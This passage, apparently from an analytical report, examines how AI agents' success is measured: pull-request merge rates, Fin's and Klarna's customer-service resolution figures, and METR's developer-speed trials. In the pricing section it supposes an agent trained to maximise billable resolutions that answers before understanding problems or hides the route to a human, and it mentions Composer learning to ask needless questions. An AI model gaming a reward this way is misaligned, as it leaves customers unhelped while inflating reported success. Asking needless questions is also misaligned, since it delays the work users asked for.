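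A company can avoid the misleading comparison by dividing the number of merged PRs by the number of tasks users gave the agent. It needs its own logs for this, because GitHub has no record of tasks that never led to a PR.

### Strict and lenient projects

Some projects merge changes more readily than others. LogicStar reports that people use Codex mainly in projects with ten stars or fewer, and that agents' merge rates drop in popular projects while humans' rates stay more stable.

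The choice of projects may determine whether Codex looks better or worse than people. In LogicStar's data for all public projects, stored in May 2026, developers had merged 93.4% of Codex's closed PRs and 80.3% of the human ones. The first AIDev paper compared agents with humans only in projects with at least 500 stars, where the rates were about 75% for Codex and 83% for humans. The two sources cover different periods, and the human rate hardly changed between them while Codex's rose by 18 points. A year of better models could explain this only if it produced nearly all of that rise. The many small projects in LogicStar's data are at least as likely a reason.

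Mazloomzadeh and colleagues tried to remove such differences. In their raw counts, Codex is ahead: maintainers merged 5,451 of its 6,057 closed PRs (90%) and 166 of Claude Code's 219 (76%). They then fitted a model that gives every project its own baseline:

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + agent + period + project

The model estimates p, the probability that maintainers merge a PR, for each agent in an average project. In these estimates the order reverses, with Claude Code at 84.3% and Codex at 73.5%. This suggests that many of Codex's PRs went to projects that merge almost everything.

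The difference between the two agents is not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that Claude Code is better. Few projects allow a direct comparison, since at most 60 of the 489 had PRs from more than one agent (the project counts for each agent add up to 549). For the other projects, the model can't separate the agent's quality from the maintainer's leniency, so it has to assume that strict and lenient projects are equally likely to choose each agent. It also doesn't adjust for the type of task or for whether a user had approved the work before the PR appeared.

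### Merges without a review

The person who merges an agent's PR is often the one who asked for it. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on Raida and Hou's study of 25,264 agent PRs from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer read the code, made any corrections and handled the merge. Such a merge is more like a user accepting an edit in Cursor than a maintainer approving a stranger's work.

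Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, reconstructed the history of 29,585 PRs. Of Codex's PRs, 76.5% reached a decision without any recorded review, while 90.3% of Copilot's were reviewed. The first AIDev paper reported a median time to merge of 18 minutes for Codex's accepted PRs, 3.9 hours for human ones and 17.2 hours for Copilot's.

Part of this contrast comes from the projects and not the tools. Chung and Hassan also looked at 34 projects that used Codex or Claude Code as well as at least one of the other agents. In those projects, humans approved 59.6% of the merged pull requests from Codex and Claude Code, compared with 49.7% of those from the other agents. Some projects require a review before any merge, but the dataset doesn't record these rules.

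People also merge one another's code without a review. In the first AIDev paper, 75.3% of human PRs had no recorded review, compared with 58.2% of agents' PRs. A year later, in a small sample from July and August 2026, Amplifying's *Autonomy* found no human reviewer for 54.5% of 268 merged agent PRs. A developer may have read the code carefully before opening the PR, which GitHub wouldn't record, but if nobody read it, the merge shows only that nobody objected.

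### Why maintainers close pull requests

A PR can go unmerged for reasons other than its quality. For the study of bug fixes, two researchers read 326 PRs that were closed without being merged. The most common reason, in 22.1% of cases, was that another PR had already solved the problem. Another 9.2% were closed for inactivity, often by an automatic rule, and 8.0% dealt with issues that had become unimportant or obsolete.

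These reasons affect the agents unequally. Inactivity accounts for 27 of the 50 Devin PRs in the sample and duplicates for another 7, or 68% in total. Of the 91 Codex PRs, these two reasons account for only 8, while failed tests account for 50.

If the sample is typical, we can roughly estimate that leaving out duplicates and inactive PRs would raise Devin's merge rate for closed bug fixes from 44% to about 71%, and Codex's from 85% to about 86%. The gap would shrink from 41 points to about 15. This correction probably goes too far, because maintainers may ignore a fix they consider poor until the PR expires. Duplicates can also reflect the agent's performance, because maintainers may choose the better or the faster of two PRs that address the same bug.

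### Judging the review as well as the outcome

For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) started from 9,799 closed PRs with human comments, all from projects with at least 500 stars, and inspected 717 of them by hand. Two people classified each of the 717 using its comments, test results and commit history.

| Outcome | What the researchers found | Share |
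|---|---|---|
| Rejected (353 PRs) | Clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests | 35.7% |
| | Workflow reasons, such as duplicates or inactivity | 31.2% |
| | No visible reason | 33.1% |
| Merged (364 PRs) | No visible feedback or correction | 79.1% |
| | The agent revised its work after feedback | 7.7% |
| | A reviewer added commits before merging | 7.7% |
| | Unclear | 5.5% |

The agents were thus clearly at fault in about a third of the rejections. The true share could be as high as 69% if they also caused every rejection without a visible reason. The lower figure may be too low, because a reviewer who thinks a PR is hopeless may well close it without comment.

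Merged PRs have the opposite problem, since an agent can get credit for a person's work. Reviewers gave feedback on or added commits to 29 of Copilot's 49 merged PRs, but only 1 of Codex's 167. One reviewer made the final corrections to a Copilot PR and then merged it, which counts the same toward the merge rate as a PR that needed no help.

It isn't clear which of these agents did better. Copilot's PRs took more of the reviewers' time, but they also got more scrutiny, and an agent that responds well to criticism is useful. Nachuma and Zibran found that PRs with at least one review were much more likely to be merged than those without. In 32 of the 60 PRs they read closely, reviewers asked for specific changes and the agent made them, and 30 of those 32 were merged. Reviewers probably choose to spend time on promising PRs, so the reviews may not have caused the merges.

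Peralta and colleagues propose to judge agents by these interactions as well as by the outcome. An evaluation would record what reviewers asked for, the test results, who wrote each commit and why a PR was closed. If the records give no reason, it would mark the case as unknown rather than as the agent's failure. An agent's profile might then be "60% merged, a third of those after corrections by a reviewer, and 10% closed as duplicates", which is more informative than the merge rate alone.

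GitHub's records limit what studies of merge rates can measure. Chung and Hassan point out that an approval after thirty seconds looks the same in GitHub's history as one after a thorough review. Peralta and colleagues could not measure how much work the reviewers' corrections took. Microsoft notes in a report on Copilot's PRs to its .NET software that merge rates also leave out the cost of computing and of running the tests.

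Even with more detailed records, two agents' merge rates would not be comparable if developers choose which agent gets each task. A company can solve this in its own codebase by randomly assigning suitable issues to the agents and counting merged PRs per assigned issue. By the usual rule of thumb for sample size, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points from a merge rate of 70% requires about 336 issues per agent.

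The reviewers should not know which agent wrote the code, but removing its name may not be enough. Ghaleb trained a classifier that identified the five agents with high accuracy even with their names and standard phrases removed. It relied almost entirely on how the agents write PR descriptions and commit messages, and the code added very little. A reviewer who works with both agents every day could learn to recognise them this way too, so the company may also have to rewrite the descriptions in a common style.

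## Resolution rates of customer service agents

Most companies judge customer service agents by their resolution rate. Unlike a pull request, which is merged only after somebody accepts it, a conversation can count as resolved because the customer didn't reply, and many of the conversations counted end this way. The customer may have found the answer or given up, much as a Cursor user may keep code without having read it.

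The best-documented case is Fin, an agent that answers customers' questions on behalf of other companies. Its maker, long known as Intercom, has since renamed itself Fin. Salesforce agreed in June 2026 to buy the company for $3.6 billion (Hsiao, 2026, *Salesforce agrees to buy Fin in US$3.6 billion AI customer service deal*). Earlier that year, Intercom put Fin's average resolution rate at 67% and said more than 7,000 teams used it.

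### How Fin counts a resolution

Intercom distinguishes two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies positively to Fin's last answer. In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. The company's billing rules, which Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, sets out, cover many cases in between:

| What happens | Does it count as a resolution? |
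|---|---|
| The customer writes "Ok thanks" after an answer | Yes, confirmed |
| The customer is annoyed by the answer and leaves without a word | Yes, assumed |
| Fin answers, then an employee joins although the customer has not asked for one | Yes |
| The customer asks for a person, Fin requests some details first, and the customer goes quiet | Yes |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer goes quiet | No |
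| Fin detects frustration and passes the customer to a person | No |
| The customer returns to the same conversation for more help | Intercom deducts it |

The fourth row appears to conflict with another statement in the same rules, that Intercom never charges when a customer explicitly asks for a human. The third row has also caused confusion. At an event in May 2025, Intercom told customers that a reply from an employee would stop a conversation from counting. It withdrew the statement after a user complained in the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025). The payments company Stripe still says in a customer story, *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, that Intercom charges for Fin only when the customer confirms that the answer worked, which Intercom's rules contradict.

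The rule for phone calls is simpler and looser. A call counts as a successful outcome if the caller asks a question, Fin answers at least once, and the call then ends.

Other companies define resolution differently, so their rates are not comparable with Fin's. The Nordic bank Lunar counts every session that ends without a handover to a human as resolved, and reports a rate of 80%. In *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* (Andersen, 2026), Lunar's technology chief, Rolf Njor Jensen, says that 70% of those sessions get the top satisfaction rating, a higher share than when people answered everything.

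That comparison favours the agent, because the sessions it finishes alone are probably the easier ones. Suppose human staff got top ratings on 75% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, and four in five questions were easy, so that their overall share was 66%. An agent that finishes only the easy questions and gets top ratings on 70% of them looks better than the staff, although the staff got 75% on the same questions.

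### What silence can hide

Suppose Fin takes part in 1,000 conversations. In 300 of them the customer confirms that the problem is solved, 350 end in silence after an answer, and 350 go to a human. The reported resolution rate is 65%. If 100 of the silent customers gave up or came back with the same problem, the agent really solved 55%. In general,

true rate = c + a(1 − g)

where c is the share of confirmed resolutions, a is the share of assumed ones, and g is the share of silent customers whose problem remains. Intercom knows c and a for every company that uses Fin, but g doesn't appear in its records unless the customer returns to the conversation. Depending on g, the true rate in the example could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. An agent with 500 confirmed and 150 assumed resolutions would report the same 65%, but its true rate could not be below 50% as long as the confirmations are sound.

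Resolution rates aren't always reliable when they count a customer's thanks as evidence that the issue was resolved. "Ok thanks" may be politeness, and a customer can sincerely thank an agent for a wrong answer. For example, a customer told that a refund is on its way might thank the agent and learn only a week later that the company's policy doesn't allow one.

The resolution rate also depends on which conversations the agent handles. If Fin answers only half of a company's enquiries and resolves 67% of those, the company has automated about a third of its customer service. If the company then sends Fin the harder half as well, the rate will probably fall even though Fin is resolving more enquiries.

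### Charging by the resolution

Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution, at most once per conversation, so the bill in the example is $643.50. If the 100 customers with unsolved problems never return to the same conversation, $99 of the bill is for failures, and each problem that Fin actually solved costs $1.17.

Fin's *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation* argues that per-resolution pricing gives the seller and the buyer the same goal, more genuine resolutions. This pricing does give the seller a reason to improve the agent that a flat fee would not. But Intercom earns as much from a customer who gives up without saying so as from one who got help, and it usually earns nothing from a customer who reaches a human.

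Suppose a new version of the agent makes the option of talking to a person harder to find. Fifty customers who would have gone to a human now give up. The reported rate rises from 65% to 70% and the bill goes up by $49.50, while the true rate stays at 55%. The new version would win an A/B test on the reported resolution rate. The company that buys the service may not object, since it saves the cost of 50 conversations with its staff.

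Under Intercom's rules, the company earns $0.99 if the customer doesn't reply after an answer, but nothing if the customer doesn't reply after a clarifying question. A model trained to maximise billable resolutions would therefore tend to answer before it had understood the problem. This is the opposite of the incentive that taught Cursor's Composer to ask needless questions.

Some of Intercom's rules work against these incentives. By default, Fin hands over customers who seem frustrated, and Intercom gives up the fee. Intercom also deducts a resolution when the customer returns to the same conversation, even in a later billing period. As written, though, this rule doesn't cover a customer who phones or starts a new chat. If the customer stops replying in the second chat too, Intercom counts two resolutions and charges $1.98 for one unsolved problem.

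Since March 12, 2026, Intercom has charged for "outcomes", which include some handovers to humans, so a company can't work out its resolution rate from its invoice. If a company writes a procedure for disputed payments that ends with a handover to the billing team, Intercom charges $0.99 when Fin follows it. If the same customer reaches the same team under a general escalation rule, the handover is free. The resolution rate excludes both handovers. Intercom reasonably justifies the change by saying that a company may want a person to make the final decision in complex cases, and that an agent still does useful work by gathering the facts first.

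### What Klarna measured in 2024

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the most widely quoted claims about an agent in customer service. Its assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models, had been live worldwide for a month when Klarna (2024) announced the results in a press release. The claims rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Basis | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of all chats | Count | How many of them solved the problem |
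| Errands take under 2 minutes, previously 11 | Measured times | Whether this includes chats that went on to a human |
| 25% fewer repeat inquiries | Count | Whether customers got help or stopped asking |
| Satisfaction on a par with human staff | Ratings | Who answered, and how hard their problems were |
| More accurate than before | Inference from the repeat inquiries | Whether anyone checked the answers |
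| Work of 700 full-time staff | Calculation | The method |
| $40 million more profit in 2024 | Forecast | The actual effect |

The repeat inquiries are the best evidence in the list because they depend on what customers did later, not on how the chat ended. But some people may have avoided contacting the chatbot again, as TechRadar pointed out at the time in *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment*.

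The time saved depends on who is in the average. Suppose the assistant finishes 65% of chats in 2 minutes, and the other 35% of customers spend 5 minutes with it and then 11 with a human. The average over all customers is

0.65 × 2 + 0.35 × (5 + 11) = 6.9 minutes

This is a good result compared with 11 minutes, but the saving is 37% rather than the 82% implied by finished chats alone.

The figure of 700 jobs is harder to reconstruct. If 700 people shared 2.3 million conversations a month, each would handle about 3,300, or 20 an hour in a 160-hour month. Someone who spent 11 minutes on each conversation, one at a time, would handle five or six an hour, and the same work would take about 2,600 people. Staff often handle several chats at once, and part of the 11 minutes was probably waiting time, so 700 may be a fair or even cautious estimate, but Klarna has not published the assumptions behind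 it.

Klarna's customer service and operations costs were already falling before it launched the assistant. Fintech Takes shows that they fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024, a drop of 16% in the year before the launch and 15% in the year after it. The assistant may have made the second drop possible, since easy savings run out. But crediting it with the whole $37 million assumes that costs would otherwise have stopped falling the month it launched.

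### The return of human staff

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" when the company organised its customer service, and had led to "lower quality". Fortune (2025) took this to mean that chatbots were not as good as people at some jobs. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna was testing a scheme in which people answer customers from home, and hoped these remote workers would eventually replace the few thousand it hired through outside firms.

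According to many headlines, Klarna's use of AI had failed. Siemiatkowski, Klarna's CEO, disputed this within days in an interview with Kantrowitz (2025, *Klarna CEO*) and said the company was giving AI more customer service work.

The two statements are compatible. In the Bloomberg interview, Siemiatkowski followed his remark about quality by promising to invest in human support, so he may have been criticising the human support as much as the chatbot. When an assistant takes over the simple chats, staff are left with the difficult ones, and a company that judges the whole department by cost will be tempted to cut spending on those too. Customers could already choose to talk to a human in 2024, but that option helps them only if the human support is good.

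Klarna has not published the quality measurements behind the statement, so outsiders can't tell how large the decline was or which part of the service it affected. The 2024 satisfaction scores don't show this either, because they covered only the first month.

Klarna later continued to describe the assistant's output in terms of jobs. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski told investors that the assistant did the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). In February 2026, Fortune reported the company's figure as 800 full-time staff (Fortune, 2026).

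By then Siemiatkowski was describing a two-tier service, with AI handling basic requests and people providing a "VIP" level for anyone who wants human contact. *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Klarna now recruits enthusiastic customers to work part-time in support. Siemiatkowski called their satisfaction scores "through the roof" but again gave no numbers. Even if he had, the scores would need careful interpretation, since people who choose to speak to a fellow enthusiast may be easier to please. He also repeated that the company had focused too much on cost.

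The firmest figures from 2026 are financial. Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026) reports customer service and operations costs of $51 million for the last quarter of 2025, up from $46 million a year earlier. Over the same year, active customers rose from 92 million to 118 million, so the quarterly cost per customer fell from 50 to 43 cents. Klarna serves these customers with both AI and human staff. The figures can't show whether it has fixed the quality problems that Siemiatkowski complained about.

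### A study with a comparison group

Klarna compared its results with the assistant to its own earlier results. A stronger design compares people who have a tool with people who don't have it yet, over the same months. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) does this with data on 5,172 customer support workers at a company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant read each chat as it happened and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore.

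The main outcome was the number of issues a worker resolved per hour. The staged rollout makes it possible to subtract changes that would have happened without the tool. Suppose workers who receive the tool go from 2.0 to 2.4 issues per hour, while those still waiting for it go from 2.0 to 2.1, perhaps because a software update made everyone's problems a little easier. The estimated effect of the tool is then 0.3 issues per hour, or 15%, compared with 20% from a simple before-and-after comparison.

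Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an average gain of 15%. New and less skilled workers improved by about a third, while the most experienced gained little. Workers with the tool and two months' experience performed about as well as workers without it who had more than six months' experience. This is likely because the model was trained on the best workers' chats, so its suggestions reflected habits that beginners lacked and the best workers already had.

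Issues resolved per hour can mislead on its own, because it combines speed with success:

issues resolved per hour = chats per hour × share of chats resolved

A worker who goes from 2.5 chats an hour with 80% resolved to 3 chats with 70% resolved solves slightly more issues per hour (2.1 instead of 2.0), but leaves almost twice as many customers per hour without a solution (0.9 instead of 0.5). The researchers therefore checked quality separately. The share of issues resolved rose slightly, customers' satisfaction ratings did not change significantly, and fewer customers asked to speak to a manager. But quality fell a little among the most skilled workers, perhaps because they sometimes accepted suggestions that were worse than what they would have written.

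The company didn't randomly choose who got the tool first in the main rollout, so the result depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. It is also weak evidence about agents like Fin, which work alone, because workers in the study could discard a bad suggestion before the customer saw it.

The design would work for such an agent, though. A company could randomly assign customers to the agent or to a human, then count how many in each group had their problem solved after a week. The agent's group should include customers it passed on to a human, and all the time they spent, because leaving them out would bring back the easy-question problem. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a difference of five percentage points from a rate of 55% takes about 1,600 customers per group, and a large company gets that many within hours.

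### How to find false resolutions

The easiest way to check an assumed resolution is to look for any new message, call or email from the same customer within, say, seven days. The company has to search all channels, because customers who have given up on a chatbot tend to pick up the phone. Some customers will write about something new, so the company needs to compare the rate of repeat contact with a baseline. If 12% of customers contact the company again after a human has solved their problem, and 20% do so after an assumed resolution, the extra 8 percentage points are probably mostly customers whose problem wasn't solved.

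Companies that use Fin can do part of this from their own records. A post in the forum thread *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* suggests exporting a month of conversations, plus the week before and the week after, and looking for those that customers reopened or employees replied to.

Counting repeat contacts misses customers who give up and never contact support again. Some of them complain elsewhere, close their account or dispute the charge with their bank. These events are rare, and each has other possible causes, so they work better as guardrail metrics in an A/B test than as a count of the agent's mistakes.

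If an agent wrongly refuses refunds, more customers will probably dispute the charges with their banks. If it grants refunds too freely, customers confirm the resolution, rate it highly and don't contact support again, so every other measure improves while the company loses money. A fair check compares a sample of the agent's refund decisions with the written policy.

When a chat ends, customers often can't know whether their problem is solved, so a company can survey them several days later. It should send the survey to a random sample that includes the silent customers. Many won't reply, though, and as with thumbs ratings, those who do may not be typical.

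Trained reviewers can instead read a random sample of the silent conversations, which avoids the problem of missing replies. Suppose they read 200 from a month with the same proportions as in the earlier example, and judge that 57 did not solve the problem. The estimate of g is 28.5%, and the true resolution rate is

0.30 + 0.35 × (1 − 0.285) = 55%

with a margin of about 2 points either way. Two hundred transcripts take one reviewer a few days. The reviewer needs access to the order and payment systems as well, because a transcript in which the agent promises a refund looks the same whether or not the money ever arrived.

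## METR's measurements of developer speed with AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure support workers by the issues they resolved per hour because each worker handles many issues a day. Software tasks range from a one-line fix to weeks of redesign, so the number of finished tasks is a poor measure of a developer's speed. Since early 2025, METR has therefore tried to measure how long developers take to complete particular tasks with and without AI. Its first trial gave a clear and surprising answer, but METR calls the results of its second unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

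### A coin flip for each task

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which used data from February to June 2025. METR paid 16 open-source developers $150 an hour to work on their own projects. They had contributed to these projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

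Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, either as an agent or through its chat window.

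The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. To compare the two groups, Becker and colleagues fitted the model

log(time) = constant + β · AI + δ · log(forecast time without AI)

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The forecast adjusts for the difficulty of each task. This made a large difference, because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer. After the adjustment they took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

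Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but measurements showed a 19% increase on average. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take long. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without. But developers don't do the same task both ways, so they never see how long it would have taken the other way. One participant said that working with AI felt like less effort, which is easy to mistake for working faster.

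### What the first trial rules out

The coin flip prevented the developers from saving AI for the tasks that suited it. Fixing the list of tasks in advance kept extra output from counting as extra productivity. A developer with an agent may split one job into three pull requests, or write a function twice as long as necessary, but in the trial the job would still have been one task with one completion time.

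Becker and colleagues also checked for several errors that could have produced a false slowdown:

| Possible error | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers misreported their time | Used the length of their screen recordings instead | 25% slowdown, compared with 24% from reported times on the same tasks |
| They used AI when they weren't allowed to | Watched 54 recordings | 3 cases |
| They didn't use AI when they could | Watched 44 recordings | No AI in 16.4% of tasks |
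| They left some assigned tasks unfinished | Kept only developers who had no such tasks | 21% slowdown |
| Reviewers hadn't yet looked at some of the changes | Made extreme assumptions about the missing review time | 14% to 23% slowdown |

A remaining problem is that tasks can grow. A request to add tests to a module might lead to ten tests or forty. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, though that difference may be due to chance (p = 0.16). Developers who said AI had made their tasks bigger were slowed down less than the others, so extra work probably doesn't explain the result. Several participants also said that being in a study had sometimes led them to use AI when it didn't help.

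The result is harder to apply to other developers. Of 21 possible causes of the slowdown, Becker and colleagues found evidence for five, including the participants' deep knowledge of their code, the projects' size and the AI's unreliability. Participants accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. Someone starting a small project in an unfamiliar language might well have been faster with the same tools.

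These explanations are tentative because the study had only 16 developers. In one analysis, the only developer who reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to finish tasks about 25% sooner with AI. A second developer later told METR that they had misreported their experience and also had more than 50 hours. Including their tasks reduced the apparent gain to roughly zero.

The interval from 2% to 39% also doesn't cover how much the result might change with different developers, projects or tools, so 19% isn't a general figure for AI's effect on programming, even in early 2025. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates this variation by assuming that such results vary about as much as those of medical or economic trials. Based on one set of economic trials, a repeat could plausibly find anything from developers working 2.4 times as fast with AI to tasks taking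 2.8 times as long. The estimated probability that AI slowed developers down on average ranges from 66% to 79%, depending on the assumptions. Most of this uncertainty comes from the assumptions, because a single trial can't show how much results vary between trials.

### The second trial and the people who would not join

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with the same basic design. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part. METR (2026) has data on more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

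| Group | Change in task time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers seem to have gone from a slowdown to a speedup of similar size within a year. However, both intervals from the second trial include zero, and METR considers the data very weak evidence of how much the effect has changed. METR still thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this largely on conversations with participants.

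The main problem was that more developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, so the trial was missing some of the people who expected to gain most from using AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred others, so the rise in refusals is not a reliable measure of how much developers value it.

Of the developers who joined, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", because the same issues would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared programming without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished no such tasks.

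Agents had also made working time harder to define. A developer might spend 10 minutes instructing an agent, work on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then spend 10 minutes reviewing the result. The task has taken 20 minutes of the developer's attention but an hour by the clock. If it would have taken 50 minutes by hand, the agent has saved 60% of the time by the first measure but added 20% by the second. Several participants told METR that this made their time hard to report.

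### How withheld tasks hide a saving

An example shows how much the missing tasks can matter. A developer has ten tasks. Seven take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the other three take 10 hours each by hand but 2 hours with an agent. The whole list takes 44 hours without AI (7 × 2 + 3 × 10) and 20 hours with it, a saving of 55%.

If the developer withholds the three long tasks, the trial includes only the seven tasks on which AI makes no difference. The measured saving is then zero, which is correct for those seven tasks but wrong for the developer's work as a whole.

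| Long tasks withheld | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 20 | 55% |
| 1 | 34 | 18 | 47% |
| 2 | 24 | 16 | 33% |
| 3 | 14 | 14 | 0% |

Random assignment can't correct this, because the developer makes the selection before the assignment. A company that runs an A/B test on two versions of an agent rarely has this problem, because both groups keep using the agent.

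The estimated saving also depends on the kind of average. A model of log times, like the one METR used in its first trial, averages proportional changes and gives every task the same weight. Even with all ten tasks included, the estimated saving would be about 38%, because cutting three of the times to a fifth multiplies the geometric mean of all ten by 0.2^0.3, or about 0.62. A manager who wants to know how much of the week AI frees up needs the 55% figure, which gives every hour the same weight.

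Withholding tasks lowers the estimate only if developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they can. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) examines this question using the second trial's published data. AI reduced the time taken by 6% across all tasks. The reduction was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. This suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps, but TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference, and did not calculate the uncertainty.

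TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest gains in the data, which raised the estimate to about 20%. If the missing tasks were more like the 20-hour jobs that the participant described, the true figure would be far higher. Analyzing the submitted tasks cannot show what the missing ones were like.

### Trials in which everyone has AI

METR considered several ways around the problem. Shorter trials with higher pay could lead more people to agree to work without AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more people would then refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

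A third option is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model further training). METR randomly assigned them to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

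In this design, nobody can withhold a task and nobody has to work without AI. But it measures only how much better the newer model is, so the total effect of AI remains unknown. It also covers a single task with an unusually clear measure of success, the script's running time. If the Opus 4.6 group had almost stopped making progress by the eighth hour, a small difference in quality between the final scripts would appear as a large difference in time.

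Some companies still run small comparisons with a group that works without AI, and the group with AI doesn't always do better. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports on two test days at a robotics company. On the first day, two developers attempted each of six tasks with an agent and two attempted it without AI. Within the time limit, developers finished 3 of the 12 attempts with the agent and 9 of the 12 without AI. On one task with a 30-minute limit, the two developers without AI took 14 and 26 minutes, and both developers with the agent ran out of time.

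With so few people, differences in skill or a badly chosen tool could explain much of this gap. The agent also helped with the documentation job, which nobody finished. Both attempts with the agent partly met the requirements, and neither attempt without it did.

### Estimating time from transcripts

Agents produce a transcript of every session, so a company can also try to estimate the time saved without running a trial. In a prototype of this method, METR used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had generated in January 2026. For each person and day, it calculated

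time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

To estimate the time with AI, METR divided the day into 10-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. It counted each window only once, even if the person had several sessions open. To estimate the time without AI, METR had a language model read a shortened transcript and the changes to the code, then estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same result. METR told the model to leave out work that the user had rejected and bugs that the agent had introduced and then fixed.

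The factor ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 from person to person. The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 agents running at once (not counting helpers those agents started), while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may therefore save a lot of time, and METR's trials could have missed much of that saving because they timed one task after another. But with seven people, the difference could equally come from the kind of work this person does.

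Both estimates in the formula are rough. METR compared the judge's estimates with 34 made by its staff, and the judge's were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and usually higher. The estimate of time with AI can be too low or too high. A developer who types one short request is credited with 10 minutes of work, whether they then study the result for 25 minutes or go to lunch.

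The judge also tends to count a task as successful if the user left the session without complaining, but a developer who has given up on the agent may also leave silently. Intercom's assumed resolutions have the same weakness, since a customer who gives up may not complain either.

METR treats the factor as a soft upper limit on how much more productive AI makes a person, partly because people use Claude Code for only part of the day. Someone who codes with it for four hours at a factor of 4 and spends another four hours in meetings does work that would have taken 20 hours without AI (4 × 4 + 4), which is a factor of 2.5 over the eight-hour day. Staff also tend to do tasks they specialise in, so without AI they would have needed less time than the judge estimates for a general engineer. The limit is soft because a person may gain more from AI in work that doesn't appear in these transcripts.

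Another reason is that some of the work would not have been done without AI. One staff member thought this was true of 3.5 out of 8 pull requests, which made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. Suppose the judge estimates that a person's work would have taken 40 hours by hand, and the person spent 10 hours on it with AI. The apparent saving is 30 hours. But if the person would have skipped 47% of that work without AI, they would have spent only about 21 hours, so they really saved 11. The extra work has some value too, though probably less than 19 hours' worth, or the person would have done it anyway.

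Several staff members also estimated their own speedup at the end of the day, and all of their estimates were lower than the judge's. If they overrated AI as much as the developers in the first trial did, the judge's figures are even further above the true speedup. However, METR's staff know about that trial and may have become more cautious than most.

### Time saved, work done and value produced

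Even perfect measurements of time would not show how much more useful work gets done. METR (2026) separates three quantities that people often treat as one: how much faster AI makes the tasks someone did before it was available, how much longer their current tasks would take without it, and how much more value the person produces with it.

In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so they finish four documents and eight pull requests.

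| Quantity | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old tasks | 8 hours of work now take 6 | 33% |
| Speed on the new tasks | 8 hours of work would have taken 12 | 50% |
| Value, if value = √(documents × pull requests) | √(4 × 8) / √(4 × 4) = 1.41 | 41% |

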